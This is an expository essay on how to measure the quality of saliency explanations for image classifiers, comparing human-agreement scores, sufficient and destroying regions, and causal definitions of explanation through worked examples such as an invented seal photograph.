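# Measuring the quality of saliency explanations: why the best image region depends on its use

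## Classifiers, saliency maps and the problem of comparing two highlighted regions

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each category it has learned, such as "seal", "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters. A person cannot read from those parameters why one picture got a high number for "seal". A saliency explanation partly solves this problem for a single picture by marking the part on which the classifier supposedly relied. There are dozens of methods for making such explanations, and two of them will often mark different parts of the same picture for the same classifier. Choosing between the two markings requires a measure of how good an explanation is. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

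Saliency explanations matter in practice because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a data set in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Snow is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the class. Measuring accuracy on more pictures of the same kind will not reveal the shortcut, but an explanation that marks the snow might, if it correctly shows what the classifier relies on.

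### What the classifier outputs

The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had learned 1000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs. For an image $I$ and a class $c$ it computes a raw score $S_c(I)$, which can be any real number. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

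The exponential makes every output positive, and the division makes the outputs sum to one (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). The *classifier score* is the number a classifier gives to one class for one image, and it is usually this probability.

Because softmax divides by a sum over all classes, hiding part of a picture can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the score of another. Suppose a classifier knows three classes and gives a picture raw scores of 2 for "seal", 1 for "otter" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "seal" is about 0.67. If hiding a patch that looked a little like an otter lowers only the "otter" score, to −1, the probability of "seal" rises to 0.84, although the picture contains no more evidence of a seal than before. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class. Dabkowski and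 Gal use the softmax probability.

A classifier can also give a high score to a wrong answer. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a network giving 70% to "eel" for a photograph of an octopus. One can still ask for an explanation of that score, and it may be the most useful explanation for someone debugging the network.

### From a map to a region

A *saliency map* gives each pixel or region a value for how much it mattered to the classifier score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the value at pixel $p$ as $h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$, where $x$ is the image and $f$ the function that computes the score. Since $f$ appears in the formula, two classifiers can have different maps for one photograph, and so can two classes of one classifier. "Heatmap" and "attribution map" are other names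 for the same object. There are four common ways of making one:

- Gradient methods compute how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Relevance propagation starts from the score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that the pixel values add up to the score.
- Class activation maps take a late layer of the network, whose channels each record roughly where some learned feature occurs, and add the channels together with weights that reflect their importance for the class.
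- Masking methods hide parts of the image and observe what happens to the score.

These procedures compute different quantities. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient shows what change would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to assumptions built into each method, such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which reference image the method compares the picture with. They conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. Two maps can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

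A map has a value everywhere in the image, but people usually ask about a part of it ("was it the bear or the snow?"). The *selected region* is the part that remains after keeping only the map's highest values. One way to select it is to set a threshold. When Dabkowski and Gal test how well their maps locate objects, they keep everything above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and draw the tightest rectangle around it. Another way is to fix the area. Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted a starting point for outlining the object, took the pixels above the 95% quantile, which are the top twentieth of the image whatever their values. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, set the area before searching. For 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of the image, they look for the region of that size that keeps the score highest.

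The evaluator chooses the threshold that turns a saliency map into a region, so the same map can yield a small region or a large one. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) splits each map at a threshold into relevant and non-relevant pixels, and suggests choosing the threshold that gives the best value on its own quality measure. This is convenient, but it means the same measure is used to help select the region and then to evaluate it.

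### Why there is no answer key

In Molnar's chapter, the network classified a photograph of a dog behind a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. A plain gradient map marks the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, marks much the same areas. Grad-CAM, a widely used class activation method, marks only the book. The picture alone doesn't show whether the Grad-CAM map is wrong or the network did respond to something near the book. If the network did, the Grad-CAM map reveals a fault in the network that the nicer-looking maps hide.

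A classification can be checked against a label. Many data sets also include boxes that people have drawn around the object. As Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, these boxes record where the object is, but the evidence a model relies on is internal and may lie outside the box. Experts can't be hired to write down the correct explanations either, because people who understood the model well enough to do this would not need the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

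A classifier's owner can inspect every parameter and rerun every calculation, but this does not show which marked region is correct. The full calculation involves every pixel and every parameter, and a marked region is a drastic summary of it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations in general approximate the model's process and therefore lose information. To grade a summary, one must first decide what it has to preserve, which the parameters do not determine.

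Researchers therefore use *proxy measures*, numbers they can compute in place of the quality they cannot observe. Examples include the overlap between the selected region and a box drawn by a person, the score the classifier gives to the region alone, and the fall in the score when the region is removed. Singh and colleagues observe that the field has no consensus on a metric, both because there is no ground truth and because people want explanations for different and often conflicting purposes, such as debugging a model, auditing it or supporting a human decision. Even a perfect record of what the classifier relied on would not resolve the conflict between these purposes.

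### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in at least two senses, usually called *faithfulness* and *plausibility*, the terms Jacovi and Goldberg use. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual process. For a saliency map, this means how accurately it represents the classifier's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about text-processing systems, but their definitions apply unchanged to images.

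An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Their example is a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to write similar ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the model that made the decision. They think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case when decisions have consequences, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasons.

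Medical imaging has the same problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Even when a map highlights the lesion, hiding the highlighted area may barely change the prediction. In the malignant cases, most of the maps for a specific class highlighted the lesion, but the methods differed substantially in how much hiding the highlighted patches changed the network's confidence. Conversely, if the network relies on a confounder, something that merely accompanies the disease in the data, a faithful map will highlight the confounder, and a doctor will learn nothing about the disease from it.

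In a more benign example from Samek and colleagues, a map that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 marks the digit perfectly but poorly explains why the classifier chose 3 over 8. The missing strokes on the left, which would close the loops of an 8, matter a great deal to that choice. A viewer who expects the map to trace the digit may well prefer the map that explains the choice less well, and people's judgement can mislead in this way with photographs too.

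Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Because every explanation leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that any method will fail on some input, and they see little value in collecting such failures. They ask instead for graded criteria that would show when a method is faithful enough for practical use on a particular model, task or kind of input. Comparing two highlighted regions requires a similar criterion on a smaller scale.

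### One photograph, two classifiers

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate their measures with a photograph of seals. A simplified, invented version makes the differences between measures easy to calculate. It shows two seals in the sea, with a photographer's mark in a corner. Seal A covers 10% of the image, seal B another 10%, the mark M 2%, and water the remaining 78%. The seals are far enough apart that the tightest rectangle around both covers 60% of the image. Two thirds of the rectangle is water, and M lies outside it.

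Two classifiers score the photograph for the class "seal". The seal reader gives 0.95 when both seals are visible, 0.90 when either seal alone is visible, and 0.10 when neither is. The mark reader gives 0.95 whenever M is visible and 0.10 otherwise.

| Visible part | Share of the image | Seal reader | Mark reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
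| A with B | 20% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| M | 2% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Water | 78% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The classifiers behave identically on the whole photograph and differ only when part of it is missing. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that removing part of the image only takes evidence away. In fact, a black or green patch can itself count as evidence for some class.

The mark reader has a real counterpart. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared an older classifier based on Fisher vectors with a deep neural network on a standard collection of 9963 photographs. Both were accurate on horses. Relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but a source tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.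 When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Unlike the mark reader, this classifier used other features on some pictures, such as the horse and rider or the wooden hurdles of a riding course.

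Most of the evidence in that demonstration comes from the cutting and pasting. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The networks in the first condition learned to use the watermark. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well a classifier separates the two classes, where 0.5 is guessing, they fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Yet on watermarked test pictures, five gradient and propagation methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in networks from all three conditions. Whether the watermark had predicted the class or had been evenly spread explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance. Clark and colleagues did not test masking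 methods, so the result does not show that saliency maps in general are unreliable, but a bright spot on M is weak evidence, by itself, that a classifier is a mark reader.

There is no such doubt about the invented photograph, because the rules of both classifiers are given. Each of the three candidate regions could come from a saliency map. If a map has values of 0.9 on A, 0.6 on B, 0.2 on M and 0.1 on the water, a threshold of 0.5 selects A and B together, while a threshold of 0.7 or a fixed area of 10% selects only A. If a map peaks on M, keeping the highest-valued 2% of the area selects M.

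Knowing the classifiers' rules does not settle whether A, A with B, or M best explains the seal reader's 0.95, or which region best explains the mark reader's. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the usual tests of heatmaps assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, and the seal reader violates this assumption. Revealing A raises its score by 0.80 when no seal is visible, but by only 0.05 when B is already visible. No single number captures how much A matters, so a measure that grades regions has to favour one of these comparisons or combine them.

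## Agreement with human judgements of relevance

The most direct way to grade a saliency map is to ask people which part of the picture matters and check whether the map marks the same part. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, calls this kind of agreement plausibility and defines it as alignment with an explanation that people supply as correct. A map for pneumonia, for example, should highlight the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it. These scores are easy to compute because many data sets already contain human annotations and the classifier doesn't have to be run again. Their main weakness is that they don't take the classifier into account.

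### Ways of scoring agreement

The commonest score is *intersection over union*, or IoU. If $R$ is the selected region and $G$ is the region that people annotated, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(R,G)=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that don't overlap. It falls if the selected region misses part of the annotation or extends outside it. Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest rectangle around the selected region and count the image as a success if the rectangle's IoU with any annotated box exceeds 0.5. The *localisation error* is the percentage of images that fail this test.

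IoU needs a threshold to turn the map into a region. The *pointing game* avoids this by looking only at the map's highest point, which either falls inside the annotation or doesn't. Another option is to use the whole map and compute the share of saliency inside the annotation:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}h_p}{\sum_p h_p}$$

where $h_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$. A large annotation will catch a large share of almost any map, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also divide the share by the fraction of the image that the annotation covers. They call the result *lift*. A map with the same value everywhere has a lift of 1.

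Annotations are often crude, and some scores allow for this. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes much larger than the disease. Besides two versions of the share, they report "annotation coverage", the fraction of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels are salient.

A human attention mask replaces the single outline with graded values. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten people per image to outline the areas that best explained the target object. Areas that more people chose get higher values, so an animal's face usually counts for more than its flank. The score is one minus the average absolute pixel difference between the saliency map and the mask, and it needs no threshold.

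These scores can rank the same maps differently. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method put its highest point inside the annotated box on 95% of images, compared with 88% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But its average IoU was 26%, compared with 43% for Grad-CAM++. The objects filled 44% of the picture on average, and a diffuse map covers more of a large box than a compact map does. For objects smaller than a tenth of the picture, their method had the highest IoU of any method tested.

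### Scoring the seals

Suppose an annotator outlines both seals in the invented photograph, and the annotation covers 20% of the image. Region A covers half of the annotation and nothing outside it, so its IoU is 10/20, or 0.5. A and B together score 1, and the photographer's mark M scores 0. For the other columns below, assume that each map is constant inside its region and zero elsewhere, and that each seal roughly fills its own box.

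| Selected region | IoU with both seals | Share inside | Pointing game | Dabkowski and Gal's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | hit | pass |
| A with B | 1 | 1 | hit | fail |
| M | 0 | 0 | miss | fail |

The ranking of A and A with B depends on the score. A with B has the higher IoU, while the two tie on the share and the pointing game. In the last column A ranks higher, because the tightest rectangle around both seals covers 60% of the image and its IoU with either seal's own box is only 10/60, or about 0.17. Someone who favoured either region could therefore choose a respectable agreement score that ranks it above the other.

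All of them put M last. Every entry in the table is the same whether the seal reader or the mark reader produced the classification.

### The classifier is missing from the formula

IoU is computed from a region and an annotation. The function $f$ that computes the classifier score does not appear in IoU, the pointing game, the share or the attention mask. $f$ affects these measures indirectly, because the map comes from the classifier, but they cannot be used to check whether the map reflects $f$ correctly.

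Suppose two methods try to explain the mark reader's 0.95, and one selects A with B while the other selects M. Their agreement scores are 1 and 0, respectively. This ranking is backwards, because the mark reader responds only to the mark. For the seal reader, the same scores happen to rank the regions sensibly, because that classifier uses what the annotator outlined. Telling these cases apart requires already knowing what the classifier relies on, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

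Agreement with human judgement is most misleading where an explanation would be most useful, which is when a network relies on the wrong feature. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to rely on the cross. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see a tumour will call it bad. A developer who chooses the explanation method with the best agreement on such data will discard the one that revealed the fault.

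A correct map can mark regions outside the object even when the classifier isn't using a shortcut. Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that a heatmap represents the classifier's view, not a segmentation mask (an outline of the object). Context may matter to the classifier, and so may things that are absent. The missing strokes that distinguish their handwritten 3 from an 8 would lie on blank paper, outside any outline of the digit, so a map that marks them scores worse against that outline. They also show relevance maps for a handwritten 3 when the question is "why a 9?" instead of "why a 3?". The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a closed loop, then counts as evidence against the class, and the gap at the lower left counts in its favour. An outline of the digit is the same for every class, so it can't be the right answer to both questions.

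The right map depends on the training data too. Samek and colleagues point out that a network can learn that a missing stroke separates a 3 from an 8 only if it was trained on the relevant digits. The right map for the same handwritten 3 could therefore differ between two networks, even if both classify it correctly. Samek and colleagues also observed that maps look more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate, but they saw no guarantee that human and classifier explanations would match.

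### What high and low scores have meant in practice

In Dabkowski and Gal's localisation test, a box can do fairly well without explaining anything. Their baseline is a rectangle that always sits in the centre of the picture and covers half of it, regardless of the photograph or the classifier. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which many classifiers are trained, this rectangle fails on 46.3% of images. Two published saliency methods did worse, with class activation mapping in its original form failing on 48.1% and relevance propagation on 57.8%. The other six methods beat the rectangle, with errors from 43.1% down to 36.9% for Dabkowski and Gal's own. Even a box around the entire picture passes on about 40% of images.

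Dabkowski and Gal explain the rectangle's success by the large central object in many ImageNet pictures. Much of a method's score can therefore come from how photographers frame their subjects. The figures also don't show that relevance propagation describes a classifier worse than a fixed rectangle does, because it may simply produce poor boxes. Plain gradients, with an error of 41.7%, did much better than relevance propagation on this test, but Samek and colleagues found the opposite order on other networks when they removed the highest-ranked regions and measured the fall in the classifier's score.

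A more direct check is to damage the classifier and see whether the map changes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did this with a network that sorts brain MRI scans by tumour type. They replaced the weights of its final, classifying layer with random numbers, which left it unable to tell the classes apart, and computed the maps again. The new maps from LayerCAM, a class activation method that weights each location separately, had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Yet LayerCAM had done best of the existing methods in the pointing game, with its highest point inside the tumour on 31% of scans, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM. A map that hardly depends on what the classifier learned about the classes can evidently locate tumours fairly well, perhaps because tumours stand out in the image anyway.

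Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Gliomas and meningiomas, two tumour types in that study, filled similar fractions of the scan (3.9% and 4.7%), but the median lift of the authors' method was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling around them, and the network may well have used signs outside the annotated tumour. If so, the glioma maps correctly showed what the network used but received lower scores for it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

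Pituitary tumours scored badly because they were small. They filled 1.4% of the scan on average, less than one cell of the 8-by-8 grid from which most of the methods built their maps. Grad-CAM's highest point landed inside the tumour in 1.3% of these cases. Such a coarse map can easily miss the tumour even when the network relies on nothing else.

A neat map can mislead in the same way. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for a network that recognises hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fit tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond. The paper describes the Grad-CAM maps as more accurate because the network gathers evidence from the whole hand, although anyone who had outlined the fingers would prefer Grad-CAM++.

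### The case for asking people anyway

Some researchers accept that agreement differs from faithfulness and still put agreement first. *There is More to Attention* (2025), which compares saliency maps with records of where people looked in a picture, argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because maps exist for people to interpret. Even a perfectly faithful map is useless if nobody can read it, but a map can be readable without marking what the reader expected. The map of the X-ray cross is easy to read, and it is informative because it is implausible. The same paper holds that plausibility scores still give insight into the model's decision-making, which is true only where the model and the viewers use the same evidence.

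Mohseni and colleagues make a more careful case. They ask whether graded attention masks capture what people want from an explanation better than plain outlines do. They assume that the explanations are faithful, and say that their benchmark isn't meant to measure fidelity to the classifier. Two hundred people rated Grad-CAM maps for pictures of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The maps' scores against the attention masks had a correlation of 0.43 with these ratings, compared with 0.27 for scores against plain outlines. The masks do better, but even scores against them account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

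No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored under 0.3 against both kinds of mask. These maps marked only one animal in pictures that contained several. To use the labels from the seal photograph, participants accepted A alone where the annotation included both A and B. They also gave lower ratings to maps that missed part of the animal than to maps that included background, so they might not mark a map down much for including a shortcut as well as the object.

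The masks have another problem when used to find faults. Mohseni and colleagues trimmed every mask to the exact outline of the object, to remove the effects of shaky hands. This is sensible, but it sets everything outside the object to zero. An explanation could therefore never get credit for highlighting a photographer's mark there, even if all ten annotators had circled it.

Collecting human ratings for every new method is expensive, so Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built the PASTA score, which predicts how people would rate a new explanation. They based it on 633,000 ratings that they gathered from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods. For a saliency map, a pretrained image model converts the picture, overlaid with the heatmap, into a list of numbers. A small network then uses these numbers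 and the class label to predict a rating from 1 to 5. In the main version, this rating measures how well the explanation matches the way the annotator would have explained the class. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for a randomly chosen annotator.

The classifier's behaviour isn't an input here either, and Kazmierczak and colleagues show what can happen as a result. They modified RISE, a masking method that tries many random masks on a picture and favours those that keep the class score high. In their version each mask gets the weight

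$$w=\lambda S_{\text{PASTA}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{proba}}$$

where $S_{\text{proba}}$ is the class score on the masked picture and $\lambda$ sets how much the predicted human rating counts. At $\lambda=1$ the classifier drops out altogether. In one of their two example pictures, moving from 0 to 1 raised the PASTA score from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033, and the map began to mark areas with no basis in the original explanation. In the other picture faithfulness barely changed. They warn that a method optimised only for human preference would neglect the model's true behaviour, and they intend the score for use alongside measures of faithfulness.

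Using PASTA only to choose among maps from standard methods did not visibly reduce faithfulness. Choosing the map it rated highest for each picture gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, against 0.058 for all the methods together. Both numbers are close to zero, so this isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that human preference could reasonably be used to choose among maps that have already passed other tests.

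### When human and machine attention differ

Other studies compare maps of human attention with maps of machine attention. Müller, Thoß and colleagues review these studies in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* and report that they usually find low to medium similarity. They give three possible explanations. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the saliency method may misrepresent which parts the network uses, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. A similarity score can't show which explanation is correct. The remedy would be to retrain the network in the first case, replace the saliency method in the second, and get a better annotation in the third.

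The strongest evidence that human attention can be a very good guide to what a classifier uses comes from a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which Müller and colleagues discuss. Maps of human eye movements matched a network's behaviour better than four saliency methods did, even though the people were not trying to explain the network. But Liu and colleagues could discover this only by testing the maps on the network. If the network had been a mark reader, the same eye movements would have been a very poor guide, and no comparison between maps would have shown this.

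Müller and colleagues' results show that what people find relevant depends on how it is measured. They cut segments covering 5% of the picture out of photographs, some following people's gaze and others following outlines that people drew by hand. For pictures of single objects, participants rated the two kinds about equally good, with averages of 9.4 out of 10 for gaze and 9.7 for drawings. But with everything else blacked out, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80% of the drawn segments and only 35% of the gaze segments. Segments from two saliency methods, computed from the same network, reached 30% and 50%. There were only 20 pictures of each type, and no segment of this size worked for indoor scenes. Still, a benchmark built on gaze and one built on drawings could score the network's maps quite differently, and the participants' ratings would provide little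 reason to choose between them.

### Where agreement is the right target

Sometimes the user only wants to find the object, perhaps to crop a photograph or start an outline. The annotated box is then the correct answer by definition, and a map that marked the snow behind a polar bear would fail, even if the classifier had relied on the snow. Dabkowski and Gal's method is useful for this purpose. Its best localisation error was 36.7% with no location data in training, compared with 34.3% for a system trained on annotated boxes.

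Agreement can also test the classifier rather than the explanation, provided there are independent grounds for trusting the map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that a map far outside the region a clinician would consider relevant should prompt a review of the case. Low average agreement over many images could similarly reveal a classifier that gets its accuracy from context. If the map's faithfulness is in doubt, however, a low score could be due to either the classifier or the explanation.

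Faruqui and Dubey go further and use agreement to train the classifier. During training they add a penalty equal to the fraction of the map's most salient half that falls outside the radiologists' boxes. In their example of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the maps moved from large parts of the scan into the boxes, while peak accuracy fell by about one percentage point. All three of their explanation measures compare the map with the boxes. Because the penalty acts on the map, these measures can't show that the evidence the network uses moved too, although Faruqui and Dubey describe the result as better "spatial faithfulness".

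*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines that gap in a controlled setting where the network can use a shortcut. Training methods that improved the plausibility of explanations improved their fidelity less consistently. One method made networks more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground, but lowered the fidelity of their explanations. The paper concludes that fidelity needs to be measured separately. It adds that high fidelity alone doesn't show that a model uses the intended evidence, because an explanation can also faithfully show that the model relies on a shortcut.

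Finally, agreement with human judgements can measure faithfulness when the only information the classifier can use is in the regions people mark as relevant. Domeniconi and colleagues use synthetic pictures whose backgrounds carry no information about the class, so marking the background is certainly an error. Ordinary photographs don't meet this condition. If a data set shows a bird species only among trees, a network may use the trees to identify it, so an outline of the bird is no longer a reliable standard for judging the explanation.

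Even if only seals could predict the class "seal", the outline would not fully determine the right answer. M and the water would be wrong for any accurate classifier, but A and A with B would both remain possible. The larger region fills the outline, but that would not show how much of the two seals the classifier needs. To find that out, we would have to run the classifier on parts of the picture.

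## Regions that suffice for a decision and regions that destroy it

One can test a region by running the classifier on that region alone or on the rest of the picture. Dabkowski and Gal define a region for each test. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest one that alone allows a confident classification. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest one whose removal prevents a confident classification. Neither definition depends on what people consider relevant, so a photographer's mark can qualify as well as a seal.

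Dabkowski and Gal used the same search procedure to find both regions in a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident that this fragment is a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal think even a person would find it hard to recognise. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for all the seals. One face left visible could be enough for the classifier to detect a seal.

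### Redundant and combined evidence

The invented seal photograph shows why the two regions can differ. In this example, each seal (A and B) and the photographer's mark (M) is indivisible, and a classification is confident if its score is at least 0.90. The seal reader still scores 0.90 with only one seal visible, so A alone or B alone is a smallest sufficient region, and the smallest destroying region must include both seals. The mark reader's score depends only on M, so M is both its smallest sufficient region and its smallest destroying region.

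The two seals are redundant evidence. Redundancy makes the sufficient region small, because one copy of the evidence is enough, and the destroying region large, because every copy must be removed.

Evidence that works only in combination has the opposite effect. If we raise the threshold to 0.95, the seal reader needs both seals, so hiding either one prevents a confident classification.

| What a confident classification needs | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
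|---|---|---|
| Either seal (seal reader, threshold 0.90) | A or B (10%) | A with B (20%) |
| Both seals (seal reader, threshold 0.95) | A with B (20%) | A or B (10%) |
| The mark (mark reader, either threshold) | M (2%) | M (2%) |

When a decision needs both seals, a region that suffices for it must contain both, but removing either one is enough to destroy it, so the two regions differ. They coincide when the decision rests on a single indivisible piece of evidence, like M.

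Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this relationship in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The paper shows that the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction and the minimal sets whose alteration can change it are minimal hitting sets of each other. A destroying region must therefore contain both A and B if each suffices alone, but needs to contain only one seal if only the pair suffices.

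They also used small destroying sets to find a shortcut. They trained a model made of decision trees to tell genuine handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. Changing a single pixel near the edge of the picture could change the prediction for a genuine 6. Some of the generated digits had stray grey pixels at the edge, which genuine ones rarely have, and the model had learned to detect them.

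Dabkowski and Gal would like a single region that does well on both tests, although the concentration score they propose uses only sufficiency. Their method looks for a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{kept}}+a\,(p_{\text{hidden}})^{b}+c\cdot\text{raggedness}(m)+d\cdot\text{size}(m)$$

$p_{\text{kept}}$ is the probability of the class when only the masked part remains, and $p_{\text{hidden}}$ is the probability when that part is missing. The first term penalises a region that is not sufficient, and the second penalises one whose removal leaves the class likely. The last two terms penalise ragged masks and large ones. The constants $a$ to $d$ set the balance between the terms.

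Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) also point out, in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, that a small sufficient set can leave out important features. They therefore combine the searches for sufficient and necessary sets, weighting the two by a number between 0 and 1. For the seal reader, the region that passes both tests is A and B together, at either threshold. This region covers all the evidence but does not show whether one seal would have been enough.

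### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give formal definitions based on the theory of actual causality, which analyses what it means for one event to have caused another. Let $N(x)$ be the class with the highest score for picture $x$. Let $x_R$ be the picture with everything outside region $R$ replaced, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the picture with $R$ itself replaced. Then $R$ is

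- *sufficient* if $N(x_R)=N(x)$
- *necessary* if $N(x_{\setminus R})\neq N(x)$
- *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary
- *1-complete* if it is complete and $x_R$ also gets the same confidence as the original picture.

A sufficient, necessary or complete explanation must also be minimal, which means that no smaller region inside it meets the same conditions. A minimal region need not be the smallest one in the image that meets them. If seal B were twice as large as seal A, each would still be a minimal sufficient region, but only A would be the smallest. Kelly and Chockler also define *δ-complete* explanations, which must keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence.

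Suppose "seal" is the top class whenever the seal reader's score is at least 0.90, and another class is on top when the score is 0.10. Then A and B are each sufficient alone, and the region combining A and B is necessary, complete and 1-complete. The extra seal adds only 0.05 to the score, but a region must include both seals to match the original confidence.

These definitions use the top class instead of a confidence threshold, so a region can be sufficient even when the classifier's confidence in the class is very low, as long as every other class scores lower. The region can even be empty if the classifier already assigns the class to a completely blank picture. This matters for classes defined by the absence of something. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, compute sufficient and complete explanations for brain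 scans that a classifier labels as showing a tumour, but consider them less informative for scans labelled healthy. Hiding parts of a scan helps to locate a tumour, which a healthy scan doesn't have.

Logic-based explanations have stronger requirements. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features, such as pixels in an image, that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is equivalent to a stricter form of their sufficient explanation, one that must hold in every possible context rather than for just one replacement value. Every abductive explanation therefore contains an ordinary sufficient region and may be much larger.

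A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the class while everything else stays the same. It can be smaller than a necessary explanation because it allows any change of values, whereas a necessary explanation uses one fixed replacement. In the data tables that Ignatiev and colleagues analysed, such as lending records, abductive explanations tended to be larger than contrastive ones, while in the photograph of seals the sufficient region was the smaller one. The stricter definition of sufficiency may account for some of this difference.

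Kelly and Chockler also state that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient explanations that use a single replacement value. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because seal A alone is sufficient for the seal reader, but altering A doesn't change the decision while seal B is visible. A figure in the same paper labels a contrastive explanation "necessary", which fits the definitions better.

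### Adding pixels can change the class

A classifier is *monotonic* if a sufficient region stays sufficient when more of the original picture becomes visible. The seal reader is monotonic by construction, but real image classifiers are not.

Kelly and Chockler demonstrate this with a picture that ResNet50, a widely used neural network, classifies as "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. They found a small set of its pixels that gets the same class by itself. Adding a few more pixels (10 according to the figure caption, 20 according to the main text) changes the class to "eft", a young newt. Adding all the remaining pixels changes it back to "ladybug".

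A sufficient region and a destroying region need not overlap if the classifier is not monotonic, because it can assign another class to a picture even when the sufficient region is fully visible. In a monotonic classifier they must overlap, because hiding a destroying region that missed the sufficient one would leave the sufficient region visible and the class unchanged.

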